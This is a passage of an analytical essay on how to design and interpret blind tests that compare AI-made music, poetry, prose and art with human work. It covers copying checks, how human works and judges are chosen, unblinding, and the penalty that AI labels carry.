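In October 1997, the program EMI competed at the University of Oregon with Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. Both entries were two-part inventions, short pieces that interweave two melodies. Larson's wife, the pianist Winifred Kerner, played both, along with a piece by Bach, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter presided. *Music by the numbers* (Johnson, 1997) reports that the audience took EMI's invention for genuine Bach and Larson's for the computer's. Larson called it "very disconcerting" that a program could dupe people.

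This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Johnson gives no vote count and does not say what the audience made of the real Bach. An introduction that someone added to an online copy of the article says the audience attributed the real Bach to the computer, which is odd, since they had already attributed Larson's piece to it. If everyone had guessed at random, EMI's piece would still have had a one in three chance of being picked as the Bach. With only one piece from each composer, nobody can separate EMI's ability from the merits of that one invention. Kerner presumably knew which piece was her husband's, which could have affected her playing.

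Other listening tests of EMI gave mixed results. Cope used to play what he called The Game, in which people guessed which pieces were EMI's. Hutson writes that there had been no formal studies, but that non-musicians were right about half the time and most musicians did only slightly better. An audience member at one of Cope's talks recorded a show of hands on three "Bach" pieces, in which ten people chose the real one, ten chose the program's and seven chose another composer's imitation. Hofstadter, who had once scorned the idea of such a program, says in *Sounds Like Bach* that about two thirds of the people in his lecture audiences usually picked out the genuine Bach. At the Eastman School of Music, however, nearly all the composition and theory teachers thought that an EMI mazurka was by Chopin and that a real Chopin mazurka was by the computer.

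The length and style of the pieces probably explain some of this variation. Hofstadter told Johnson that three seconds of EMI sounded like Bach to him but twenty or thirty seconds did not make sense. Linda Burman-Hall, who had played the solo part in EMI's Mozart-style piano concerto, thought the program was best at imitating restrained composers such as Bach and Mozart and less successful with Beethoven. A short piece in the style of Bach, like the one in Oregon, therefore gave EMI a favourable test.

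Cope also chose and prepared the material. *David Cope and Emily* (2010), a blog's copy of a newspaper interview, says that he limited EMI's work to 11,000 "chosen pieces". He selected source works that were similar in key and metre, and for the Mozart movement in his 1991 article he decided where phrases would repeat. The computer-music researcher Geraint Wiggins and others have criticised the lack of full source code, because outsiders cannot rerun the program to see its ordinary output. This does not show that Cope rigged the tests, but it does mean that listeners were judging the joint work of a program and a skilled composer, in unknown proportions.

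The machines did less well in a more controlled comparison. In *Deep learning's shallow gains*, Yin, Reuben and colleagues (2023) tested several music programs, including MAIA Markov, which was inspired by EMI but has public source code. MAIA Markov did as well as the strongest neural network they tested, but a significant gap remained between every program and the human composers. Newer systems may have narrowed that gap.

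### Passing by copying

A program can pass an imitation test by copying its source. If it plays an obscure Bach invention note for note, listeners who attribute the piece to Bach are right, but the organiser will count them as fooled. One example of such copying is the Chaucer in Porter and Machery's poetry set.

The risk is obvious for a program that works by cutting up scores. Hutson played EMI's music to John Harbison, a Pulitzer Prize-winning composer. Harbison correctly separated the real Chopin from the imitations, and said that one imitation contained "little chunks" that might have come from a Chopin piece but did not string together well. Cope told the Computer History Museum that EMI composes without replicating any source piece "exactly", which still allows a lot of borrowing. Tom Collins and colleagues counted notes in twenty bars from one of Cope's programs and found that 63%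 of the combinations of pitch and rhythm matched those in a piece by Chopin.

It is hard to know what to make of 63% without knowing how much Chopin's pieces overlap with one another. Yin, Reuben and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring When a Music Generation Algorithm Copies Too Much*, propose what they call an originality report to deal with this. For each passage *q* of the program's music, they find the most similar passage *r* in the source collection and calculate

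*originality*(*q*) = 1 − max *similarity*(*q*, *r*),

so that an exact copy scores zero. They do the same for human pieces in the collection, which gives a baseline for normal borrowing within the style.

One of their similarity measures shifts a passage in time and pitch until as many notes as possible line up with the other passage, then divides the number of matches by the number of notes in the fuller passage. In one bar of a Mozart quartet, 15 notes line up with a bar of Haydn that has 19, for a similarity of 0.79. Over two bars, only 18 of 52 notes match, for a similarity of 0.35. Short passages can look copied when longer ones do not, so the program and the baseline need passages of the same length. When the team followed a neural network through its training, its early output was poor and its later output contained copies of excerpts from the training pieces, and a larger collection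 did not prevent this.

Other researchers use different measures. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Music Generation* (2020) describes how Hadjeres and colleagues looked for the longest sequence in each generated piece that also occurs in the training data. The check in *MIDI-GPT* (2025) represents each passage as a grid with a cell for each of 128 pitches at each moment, and counts the cells that differ. This finds near-identical passages but would miss a copy in another key. The percentage of cells that differ can also mislead, because most cells are empty. Two single-line melodies that never share a note differ in only 2 cells out of every 128, or 1.6%.

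It helps to compare a music program with one that deliberately copies. *Whole-Song Hierarchical Generation of Symbolic Music Using Cascaded Diffusion Models* (2024) includes a "copy-bot" that pastes together bars from the training set. The real program's melodies resembled the training data about as closely as the melodies of the test pieces did, which is reassuring. Most of these methods for detecting copying need a written score, including *SSIMuse* (2025), which adapts a measure designed for comparing images. *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics* (2024) found a shortage of methods for programs that produce recordings and set out to validate five.

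All of these checks require the training data. Organisers who test a commercial model seldom have it, so they can only search published works for matches. Asking for new work on an unusual subject reduces the risk of copying because there is less to copy, but it also removes the clear standard that a known style provides.

### Choosing the human work

The Oregon audience heard music by two human composers. Bach's piece tested whether listeners could mistake EMI's work for the original, while Larson's showed how well a living person could do the same imitation. But Larson's task was not quite the same as EMI's. EMI was built to assemble music from fragments of Bach, and a theory teacher who wrote an invention that way would be open to a charge of plagiarism.

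The human competition was much weaker in the first of Köbis and Mossink's two experiments. They recruited 30 untrained writers online and gave them two opening lines to continue, for a chance at a €2 prize. The session took about 11 minutes on average. The researchers drew human poems at random from those that met basic rules, such as not being gibberish. GPT-2 had been trained on poets such as Robert Frost and William Blake. The researchers selected from its poems, which had to show at least one poetic feature, such as rhyme or alliteration. They acknowledge that critics could call this unfair to the humans. Judges correctly identified which poem was human 50.2% of the time, and they preferred the human poem in 57% of the comparisons.

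In the second experiment, the professionals' poems won 62% of comparisons with hand-picked machine poems, and judges identified the origin 53.7% of the time. Köbis and Mossink had switched to better poets and a larger version of GPT-2 at the same time. The larger model probably made the rise in the human win rate smaller, so the effect of the poets alone could have been bigger. Chakrabarty's 2025 team used writers with graduate training in creative writing, a stronger comparison than novices.

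Using famous work can distort the comparison. Judges who could name the poets in the second experiment were better at identifying the machine's poems, presumably because they recognised the originals. A celebrated poem has also been selected by the poet, by editors and by generations of readers. The formula for the best of *n* applies to it as it does to the machine's output, so comparing a random machine poem with an anthology piece favours the human side. An organiser who wants to compare typical work should draw both sides at random. For a comparison of the best work, the same person should choose from equal numbers on each side without knowing which is which.

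The human and AI works should also match in style. Alexander's readers thought that 75% of the nineteenth-century pictures were human but only 31% of the digital ones, though each group was split nearly evenly between human and AI work. Readers judging by style alone would have identified about 28% of the pictures correctly if he had paired AI pictures in nineteenth-century styles with human digital art, and about 72% with the styles swapped.

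Even his roughly balanced set had gaps. It contained several AI pictures in the Impressionist style but only one human one, a village scene by Gauguin, and readers got every one of them wrong. The two most popular pictures in the test were by AI, but human works would have taken the top two places if the Impressionist pictures had been left out. A single picture can also mislead for accidental reasons. For example, 60% of readers attributed a painting by Ingres to AI, perhaps because the Greek lettering on its temple looks like garbled English.

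### What to disclose

Readers of a published result can allow for these choices only if the organiser reports them. They need to know how many outputs the program generated, including failed runs and attempts with earlier prompts, because *n* in the formula counts everything the organiser could have shown. They also need to know who chose the works and by what rule. A chooser who resembles the judges will have a higher *ρ* and gain more from the same number of outputs.

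The organiser should list every edit, including cuts, corrections and changes of layout. For music, the list should also include any decisions about form, instruments and performance. If the task was imitation, the report should name the source works and give the results of a check for copying, with a human baseline.

The organiser should also say whether the human works were commissioned or already published, what training, time and pay their makers had, how many works were rejected, and how many judges recognised them. Ideally, the organiser should publish all the outputs so that others can draw their own sample. An organiser who still wants to show the machine's best work can give a second group of judges a random sample, as Köbis and Mossink did, and report both scores.

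## Choosing the judges

Two panels can reach opposite verdicts on the same unlabelled pages, so an organiser has to decide whose opinion the test should measure. Besides their training in the art, experts may be paid more than lay judges for the task, work harder at it, or know AI writing well enough to recognise it.

### Twenty-eight writers against three models

The most informative comparison comes from an experiment that Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon describe in two papers, one of them written with the legal scholar Jane Ginsburg. They recruited 28 writers: 27 had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree in creative writing, and one had a doctorate in English. For each of 50 famous authors, including Virginia Woolf and Han Kang, three of the writers each wrote an imitation of up to 450 words. The writers worked from 20 extracts, a description of the author's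 style and a summary of a real passage to recreate. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

For 30 living authors, the team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to turn each summary back into the passage. They left the passage the writers had to recreate out of the training data.

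The 28 writers then served as the expert judges. Three of them compared each human imitation with a machine's, without knowing which was which, and nobody judged their own work. For quality, they said which text was better written. For style, they also saw the author's original and said which imitation was closer to it.

The lay judges were college-educated people from the United States and Britain, hired through the survey site Prolific. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) used 131 of them and counted the majority vote on each pair. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used 516 and analysed every individual choice. The table shows how often the AI text won.

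| Model and question | Experts, individual choices | Experts, majority of three | 516 lay judges, individual choices | 131 lay judges, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 27% | 17% | 57% | 56% |
| Prompted, style | 29% | 28% | 51% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% | 62% | 70% | 69% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 81% | 80% | 80% |

Experts clearly preferred the human texts to those of the prompted models, but preferred the fine-tuned model's texts to the human ones. The lay judges never clearly favoured the human texts. The claim in the 2026 paper's abstract that they "consistently preferred AI writing" is too strong, because on style they were evenly split between the human texts and those of the prompted models. Even their 56% preference for AI writing on quality could be chance with only 150 pairs, though the larger sample shows that the preference was real but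 modest.

The percentages for individual choices in the first two rows have to be worked out from odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one. If a share *p* of choices goes to the AI, the result is

*OR* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] ÷ [(1 − *p*)/*p*] = [*p*/(1 − *p*)]²,

which is the square of the odds in the everyday sense. Their odds ratio of 8.16 for the fine-tuned model's style therefore means that experts chose it a little under three times as often as the human text, or 74% of the time. Likewise, what they call an eight-fold preference for human writing over the prompted models was a preference of less than three to one.

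Majority voting can also make a preference look stronger. If three independent judges each choose the human text 73% of the time, it will win the vote on about 82% of pairs. That is close to the 82.7% that Chakrabarty and Dhillon report for quality, which measures the votes of three-expert panels rather than the choices of a typical expert. But voting hardly changed the result for the prompted models' style. Comparing two studies can mislead if one counts votes and the other counts individual choices.

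### What the experts noticed

Every judge had to explain each choice in a few sentences. Lay judges often chose a text because it flowed well or was easy to follow. One of them, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long", although long sentences are typical of Wallace. Experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and quoted particular lines more often.

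Sometimes both groups noticed the same feature and valued it differently. In one pair, an expert admired a passage's idiosyncratic, internet-influenced narration because it suited the character. A lay judge found its conversational manner hard to follow and chose the plainer text. Both choices were reasonable, because the judges were asked which text was "better written" and had to decide for themselves what good writing is.

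In other cases, expert and lay judges agreed. One of each preferred the fine-tuned model's imitation of Marilynne Robinson to a human's. The lay judge called it very poetic, while the expert traced its effect to a run of parallel clauses about the wind, the sun and the evening moths. The expert's more detailed explanation does not make the preference more correct.

Differences in effort may explain some of the gap. Experts received $75 for ten quality comparisons, while the larger lay group earned about $15 an hour. The experts' explanations averaged 126 words and the lay judges' 79. But Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded lay judges who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their reasons. Careless clicking would also push the results towards 50%, and the lay judges' 70% and 80% for the fine-tuned model are well above that.

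The experts were also the competitors. They never judged their own texts, but they came from the same kind of writing programme as the people they judged and may have shared their taste. This could have helped the human writers against the prompted models, but it cannot explain why the experts later preferred the fine-tuned model.

That reversal is based on a fairly small set of texts. Each of the 30 fine-tuned models wrote one excerpt, which the team compared with all three human imitations of that author. The prompted models had imitated all 50 authors, so the two halves of the experiment used slightly different material. Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned model won more than half of the quality choices for 28 of the 30 authors. That count pools both groups of judges, and it mostly reflects the taste of lay judges, who made 63 of the 72 choices for each author.

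The human opponents were talented students imitating someone else's voice. Chakrabarty and Dhillon did not use the imitated authors' own passages as competitors, because judges might have recognised them or found them online. The experiment therefore does not show that readers prefer a fine-tuned model to Robinson herself. Excerpts of 450 words also cannot test plot or character development. All three models are from 2024 and long out of date, so the experts' verdict on the prompted ones is weak evidence of what a prompted frontier model would achieve now.

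### Experts and lay judges in other tests

Studies with only one kind of judge seem to show an even wider gap. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reanalyses five sets of ratings of short fiction and, for four of them, reports how often judges favoured the AI text.

| Judges | Human work | Machine | AI text favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses by average writers | BART-large, a small language model | 58% |
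| 10 literature students | Stories by writing students | 12 language models | 23% |
| 6 literary experts | Film synopses by Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13% |
| 7 critics and writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2% |

The percentages fall as the judges' expertise rises, but the human writers also get stronger. The business students compared a machine with ordinary writers, while the critics compared machines with *The New Yorker*. Perhaps the business students would also have preferred the magazine's stories. The table doesn't show whether they would have, because no two groups in it read the same texts, unlike the two groups in the MFA experiment. Marco and colleagues describe all the ratings as blind, but they also say that the test varied what the business students were told about the author.

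*Pron vs Prompt* (2024) tested GPT-4 against one distinguished novelist, Patricio Pron, an Argentine who writes in Spanish, and compares the idea to Deep Blue's chess match against Garry Kasparov. Pron wrote 60 synopses of imaginary films, each about 600 words long, and GPT-4 wrote 120. Six editors, scholars and teachers of writing each rated 120 of the 180 texts for qualities such as originality and narrative voice, and they strongly favoured Pron. Fiction has no agreed ranking like the one that made Kasparov the world's best chess player, so another novelist might have done better or worse. The result shows only that these six experts preferred Pron to the GPT-4 of the time.

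To find out what different readers reward, Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two texts that reader would rate higher, and recorded which features the prediction relied on. The readers fell into two clusters. One, made up mostly of lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to varied themes, rhythm and shifts of feeling.

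This fits the reasons the MFA writers and the lay judges gave. But each group of readers had its own set of texts, and a feature can help predict a choice only if the texts differ in it, so some of the clustering may reflect the texts rather than the readers. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of very short stories in Spanish, also found that literary experts and enthusiasts gave significantly different ratings, and recommends using both kinds of judge.

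### When a literary panel is divided

Judges with literary backgrounds do not always prefer human work. For *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos (2026) recruited 60 readers from Japanese literature, creative writing and publishing, and analysed the rankings of 58 after removing invalid responses. Only 62% of the 58 reported relevant qualifications or active involvement in writing. The readers saw the openings of 25 stories by professional and amateur authors, each with four endings: the author's own, one ChatGPT-4 wrote from the opening alone, one it wrote from detailed instructions, and one that combined its work with a human writer's.

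Readers ranked the endings without knowing how they were written. An ending earned 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last, so each type of ending could score between 25 and 250 points from each reader. The co-written endings averaged 145.0 points, the human ones 139.6, those ChatGPT wrote from detailed instructions 134.6, and those it wrote from the opening alone 130.7. The only statistically clear difference was between the co-written endings and those ChatGPT wrote from the opening alone.

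The human endings divided the readers most, with some giving them very high totals and others very low ones. Asano and Bastos conclude that AI made the writing more consistently acceptable instead of raising its average quality. Averages can obscure this difference, because an ending that half the panel loves and half dislikes can score the same as one that everybody finds passable. An organiser can show it by publishing the full spread of ratings.

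However, some of the human endings came from longer works and appeared to skip parts of the plot, which may explain why some readers found them incoherent. The paper also says the co-written endings ranked lowest for originality, but the readers ranked only overall quality. The claim about originality comes from later discussions with seven people.

This test was easier for the machine than the Pron test. The human writers had won minor awards at most, and ChatGPT continued an opening that already had characters and a style. The two results may differ as much because of the writers and the task as because of the judges.

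### The *New York Times* quiz

In March 2026 the *New York Times* published a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson that asked readers which of two passages they preferred. According to a forum post, *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, the quiz had five pairs. For each pair, Claude Opus 4.5 received the human passage and wrote a version in its own voice. More than 86,000 readers took part, and Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54% preferred the AI text.

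With so many readers, chance variation between them is negligible. Variation between passages is a bigger problem, since five pairs are a tiny sample of what Claude or any author can write. Readers split evenly on the extract from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*. Replacing one or two passages could have moved the overall figure to the other side of 50%.

The readers chose to take a quiz about AI writing, so they knew that each pair contained a machine's work. Some must also have recognised the famous passages. The published total does not separate novelists from people who rarely read fiction. FlowingData (2026), a website about statistics, points out that short, isolated passages do not require sustained coherence and suggests that longer ones would probably favour human writers for now.

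Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the quiz as independent support for their findings. It supports one finding, the lay judges' mild preference for prompted AI, using a much newer model than theirs. The quiz did not involve fine-tuning on an author's books and does not show how experts would have voted.

### People who can recognise AI text

A judge who recognises the machine's work is no longer blind. This ability varies enormously, and literary training may not be what matters most.

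Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read magazine and newspaper articles of under 1,000 words, half of them written by AI. In the first experiment, four people who did not use AI for writing identified 56.7% of GPT-4o's articles but also attributed about 52% of the human ones to AI. Their sensitivity, *d′*, was about 0.1. Five others, who often used AI for writing or editing, identified 92.7% of the AI articles and misattributed 3 or 4% of the human ones to AI, giving a *d′* above 3. The first group did not realise how badly they were doing, and rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the second group.

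Russell and colleagues call the second group experts, but the group's expertise was in spotting AI writing. Most were editors, proofreaders and writers. They knew which words AI overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the unskilled readers suspected any fancy word. The experts also noticed stock sentence patterns, quotations that all sounded alike and vaguely optimistic endings. The unskilled readers expected AI to write less grammatically than people, when it actually writes more grammatically.

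The paper's title makes the skill sound more common among frequent users than it was. One of the five skilled readers stood out in a pilot test. To find the others, the team tested ten more people who edited AI text and used AI often. Five passed a short test of difficult articles, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the full set of 60, so six of the ten did not qualify. One of the four unskilled readers also used AI every day, though not for writing.

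The team chose these readers for their high scores in the first experiment, so its results overstate their skill. Four further experiments with new articles are a fairer test. The five readers' majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles in the whole study, even though the later sets included paraphrased articles and some from a model told to avoid the usual signs of AI. However, one reader identified just 5 of 30 articles by the newer model o1-pro, and none of those it wrote to evade detection. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Cues that work on one model can fail on the next, so judges' ability to recognize AI writing should be checked on the model being tested.

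Most people have much less to judge by. In May 2025, a *Columbia Journalism Review* quiz asked readers to distinguish the opening sentences of five news stories from ChatGPT's versions. CJR (2025) reported an average score of 59.87% across nearly 1,500 responses. A single sentence offers few clues, and even the skilled readers in the other study might have struggled.

### How unblinding changes a result

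Suppose that a human text and a machine's are equally good, and that judges who don't know the maker split evenly between them. Now suppose that 40% of the judges recognise the machine's text, and that 80% of those choose the human one. The human text's share of the vote is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62,

so a true tie appears as a win by 62 to 38. This is bias, so more judges of the same kind will not remove it. The error would go the other way if the judges who recognised the machine were enthusiasts for AI.

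An organiser can look for this by asking the judges, once they have finished rating, which works they think a machine made. The organiser then compares the preferences of those who guessed correctly with those of the rest.

In the example, 40 of the 100 judges recognise the machine and guess correctly. Half of the other 60 guess correctly by luck, which makes 70 correct guesses. Of those 70 judges, 47 choose the human text. The 30 who guess wrongly split evenly, 15 to 15, which shows that the two texts are tied.

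Real guesses are harder to interpret because people tend to attribute work they like to a human, as Alexander's readers did with their favourite pictures. If 100 judges cannot tell which text a human wrote and split 50 to 50 between the two, but 80% of them attribute their favourite to a person, those who guess correctly will favour the human text by 40 to 10. That looks like severe unblinding, even though the overall vote is fair.

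| 100 judges, equally good texts | Guess correctly | Of these, chose the human text | Guess wrongly | Of these, chose the human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 recognise the machine | 70 | 47 | 30 | 15 |
| None do, but 80% attribute their favourite to a person | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

The share of correct guesses is 70% in the first case and 50% in the second, so it separates these two, but it cannot separate every case. If the human text is better and 70% of judges prefer it, the same habit of attributing favourites to people will make 62% of the guesses correct even if no judge can recognise which text is human.

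Asking judges for their reasons helps show whether they recognised the machine. A judge who mentions a stock phrase or an odd run of three adjectives probably has, while one who says that the other text was more moving may be guessing from taste. The organiser can also ask a separate group of similar people only to identify the maker, then check whether the human text wins by more in the pairs this group found easy. A wider margin in those pairs would still not prove that the judges had recognised the machine, because clumsy machine writing is both easier to spot and worse to read.

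### Did the MFA writers recognise the machines?

The judges in the MFA experiment gave preferences and reasons but did not guess whether a person or an AI wrote each text, so unblinding may have contributed to the experts' dislike of the prompted models. If the texts had been equally good, recognition by 46% of the experts would have been enough to produce their 73% preference for human work, provided that everyone who recognised the AI voted against it. If only 80% of those who recognised it had voted against it, as in the example, 77% of the experts would have had to recognise it. Such rates are possible among professional writers and editors, given how well the best readers did in the detection study. When they learned the results, some of the writers said they had thought they could tell AI writing from human writing.

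Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the texts through Pangram, an AI-detection program, which flagged 97% of the prompted models' texts, 3% of the fine-tuned model's and none of the human ones. They report that a higher Pangram score strongly predicted that experts would reject a prompted model's text, but was a much weaker predictor for lay judges.

This analysis adds less than it appears to, because when a detector is nearly always right, its score is almost equivalent to a label for who wrote the text. For style, moving from the bottom of Pangram's scale to the top cut the odds of an expert choosing a text by a factor of 6.3, which is almost exactly the same effect as the odds ratio of 0.16 for AI against human writing. The analysis therefore largely repeats the finding that experts preferred the human texts. It cannot show whether they recognised the AI writing and marked it down, or disliked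 the clichés that also led Pangram to flag it.

The fine-tuned model offers better evidence of the experts' taste. They chose its text as better written 58% of the time, and the judging was close to blind if people found its texts as hard to recognise as Pangram did. Fine-tuning also changed the writing, so the rise from 27% to 58% does not measure the effect of unblinding alone. A future test could separate the two effects by giving the same pairs to literary experts with and without much experience of AI text. The organiser should ask about that experience after the ratings, to avoid hinting at what to look for.

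## Telling judges who made the work: the size of the label effect

Judges who recognise a machine's prose in effect label it themselves, but an organiser can also tell them who made a work. To measure how much being told changes their ratings, the organiser needs a separate group of judges for each label, because a judge who rates the same poem first as a poet's and then as a program's can guess what the experiment is testing.

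### Why truthful labels can mislead

Suppose readers rate two texts on a seven-point scale. If they believed people had written both, they would give the human text 4.5 and the machine text 4.8. Suppose also that an AI label lowers any text's rating by 0.4 points.

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Machine text | 4.8 | 4.4 |

An organiser who uses only truthful labels will see the scores of 4.5 and 4.4 and report that the machine's text is worse by 0.1, when it is actually better by 0.3.

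Reversing the labels in a second group reveals the problem. There the machine's text scores 4.8 and the human text 4.1, a lead of 0.7. If *T* is the machine's lead under true labels and *R* is its lead under reversed ones, then

difference between the texts = (*T* + *R*)/2 and label effect = (*R* − *T*)/2.

With *T* = −0.1 and *R* = 0.7, the formulas give 0.3 and 0.4, as they should. They assume that the label lowers both texts' ratings by the same amount. If it doesn't, the second formula gives the average of the two penalties, and the first is wrong by half the difference between them.

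A third group with no labels can help show whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them. But judges without labels may still guess who made the work. In Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, Chen and colleagues found that readers without labels rated poems they thought were by humans 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale than poems they thought were by AI. Ratings from an unlabelled group may therefore reflect a mixture of judges' own guesses about who made the work.

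### Stories and poems

The largest body of evidence concerns prose and verse by ChatGPT. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, describes 16 experiments with 27,491 people recruited online. Each participant read one text and was told that either an AI or a person had written it. The human writer was identified as "a poet" in the first experiment and "a participant in a prior study" in the rest, so fame cannot explain the results. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports an average penalty of 6.2% for the AI label in experiments that ran from March 2023 to June 2024.

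A penalty expressed as a percentage of the average rating depends on where the scale starts. For a text that averages 4.72 on a scale from 1 to 7, a 6.2% penalty is 0.29 points. If the same scale ran from 0 to 6, the average would be 3.72 and the same 0.29 points would be a 7.9% penalty. Dividing the penalty in points by the standard deviation of the ratings avoids this problem. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found a standard deviation of about 1.42 for ratings of very short stories. If that is typical, 0.29 points is about 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a small effect.

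Raj and colleagues looked for texts or framings that would avoid the penalty. They compared poetry with prose, sad subjects with cheerful ones, and the first person with the third. They had some readers judge artistry and others objective quality. They also gave readers articles about AI's emotional abilities, described the model factually, or gave it a name, gender and picture.

No variation in the stories or in how the AI was presented reliably changed the penalty for the AI label. In one experiment, the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens, but a second experiment with revised stories did not confirm this. In another, giving the AI a human persona made the penalty larger, but two further experiments did not reproduce that result. Among so many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance.

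Readers also marked down work that they thought a person had written with AI's help. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read winning stories from a writing competition held between 2018 and 2022, presumably written without AI. Labelling the stories as written by an AI lowered their appeal score by 0.393 points, and labelling them as written by a person using AI lowered it by 0.390. The penalty therefore also applies to texts without the usual faults of machine writing.

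The results of an earlier preprint, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), seem to conflict with this finding. In its first experiment, 1,383 people read ChatGPT's factual or fictional pieces about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the Mona Lisa, and the label had no meaningful effect. In the second, 1,342 people read ChatGPT's poems about impermanence, regret or memory. Those told that ChatGPT had written the poems rated them lower, by 0.18 standard deviations for creativity and 0.14 for quality and enjoyment.

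The poetry experiment later became the first of the 16. The other appears to be the pilot that the team left out of the average because it included non-fiction. They report similar results with it added back.

An AI label can lower ratings without changing what people do. Abel had 654 people assess a short story labelled as human or AI work and say how much they would pay, or how much work they would do, to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their assessments but not the time they spent reading or the money or work they offered. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. An organiser who wants to predict sales or reading time should therefore measure those directly.

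The wording of the human label matters too. The human label in Porter and Machery's experiment named a poet. Chen and colleagues calculate that readers who saw it rated the poems 0.81 points higher for quality than those who saw the AI label, nearly three times the 0.29-point difference given above. The two experiments used different material, but part of the gap between these figures may well come from the names, because a label such as "T.S. Eliot" brings in the poet's reputation as well as the fact that the author was human. Labels such as "a person" and "an AI model" would keep reputation out of the comparison.

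### Reversed labels and model judges

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested judges with no labels, true labels and reversed labels. They took 30 passages, in English translation, from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), a French book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They then had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same 30 styles. Judges saw the two versions side by side and chose the one that better matched the named style.

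The human judges, 556 people hired through Prolific, each compared five pairs. Thirteen AI models did the same task. In a second study, 14 models compared Queneau's versions with versions written by each of the same 14 models. The table shows how often judges chose the AI text.

| Judges | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Reversed minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
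| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, second study | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The first row is a real example of the problem with truthful labels. Readers who saw the correct labels split almost evenly, which looks like a tie, but readers who saw no labels slightly favoured GPT-4. Averaging the results for true and reversed labels gives 54.7%, close to the 55.3% without labels.

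Haverals and Martin call the last column attribution bias. It is larger than the label effect on a single text because reversing the labels gives the AI text a human label and Queneau's text an AI one. If we treat each choice as a comparison between two equally noisy impressions, a label moved people's opinion of a text by about 0.25 standard deviations, much as in the ChatGPT experiments. For the 13 models, the figure is about 0.6.

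Each of the 13 models reacted more strongly than the people did on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most affected and Llama 4 Maverick the least. The experiments ran from April to June 2025, so they are weak evidence of how a current frontier model would react.

The original labels were uneven, since one named Queneau and his translator and the other named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI", and found about the same bias. They did not repeat it with people. A translator's credit may have suggested serious literature even to the 69% of readers who had never heard of the book.

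For the Cockney version, the models chose GPT-4's text in 9 of 39 runs when the labels were true and in 35 of 39 when they were reversed. The models also had to explain their choices, and the explanations changed with the labels. Claude 3.5 Haiku praised the translator's "extensive phonetic representation" of the accent when the labels were true, while Claude Sonnet 4 called the same text "nearly incomprehensible" when they were reversed. In the second study, reversing the labels changed the model's choice in 32.5% of 5,846 pairs of judgements. An organiser who uses a model as a judge should therefore remove every mention of the maker from what it reads, including file names and credits.

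The label affected the model judges' choices even when a text broke a rule that anyone can check. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. The models chose this faulty text in 29% of runs when it was labeled as AI-written and in 64% when it was labeled as human-written. Human readers chose it less often under the human label (6 of 33) than under the AI label (12 of 31), though with so few readers the difference could be chance.

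### Pictures

In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), Alwin de Rooij of Tilburg University combined the results of experiments on visual art and sorted them by the kind of judgement viewers made.

| Kind of judgement | Examples | Studies | Pooled effect of learning that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Colour, shape | 6 | Small, negative |
| Emotion and value | Liking, beauty, awe | 27 | Small, negative |
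| Knowledge and meaning | Intent, skill, profundity, creativity | 26 | Moderate, negative |

By convention, a "small" effect is about 0.2 standard deviations and a "moderate" one about 0.5. The measured label effect can depend on the question, and organisers should expect a larger effect when they ask how creative a picture is than when they ask how much people like it. Results for the ChatGPT poems weakly suggest the same pattern, as the label lowered creativity ratings slightly more than enjoyment ratings.

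The sensory result is the most surprising, since a label cannot change the colours in a picture. But it comes from only six studies, and viewers who dislike a picture may call its colours dull without seeing them differently.

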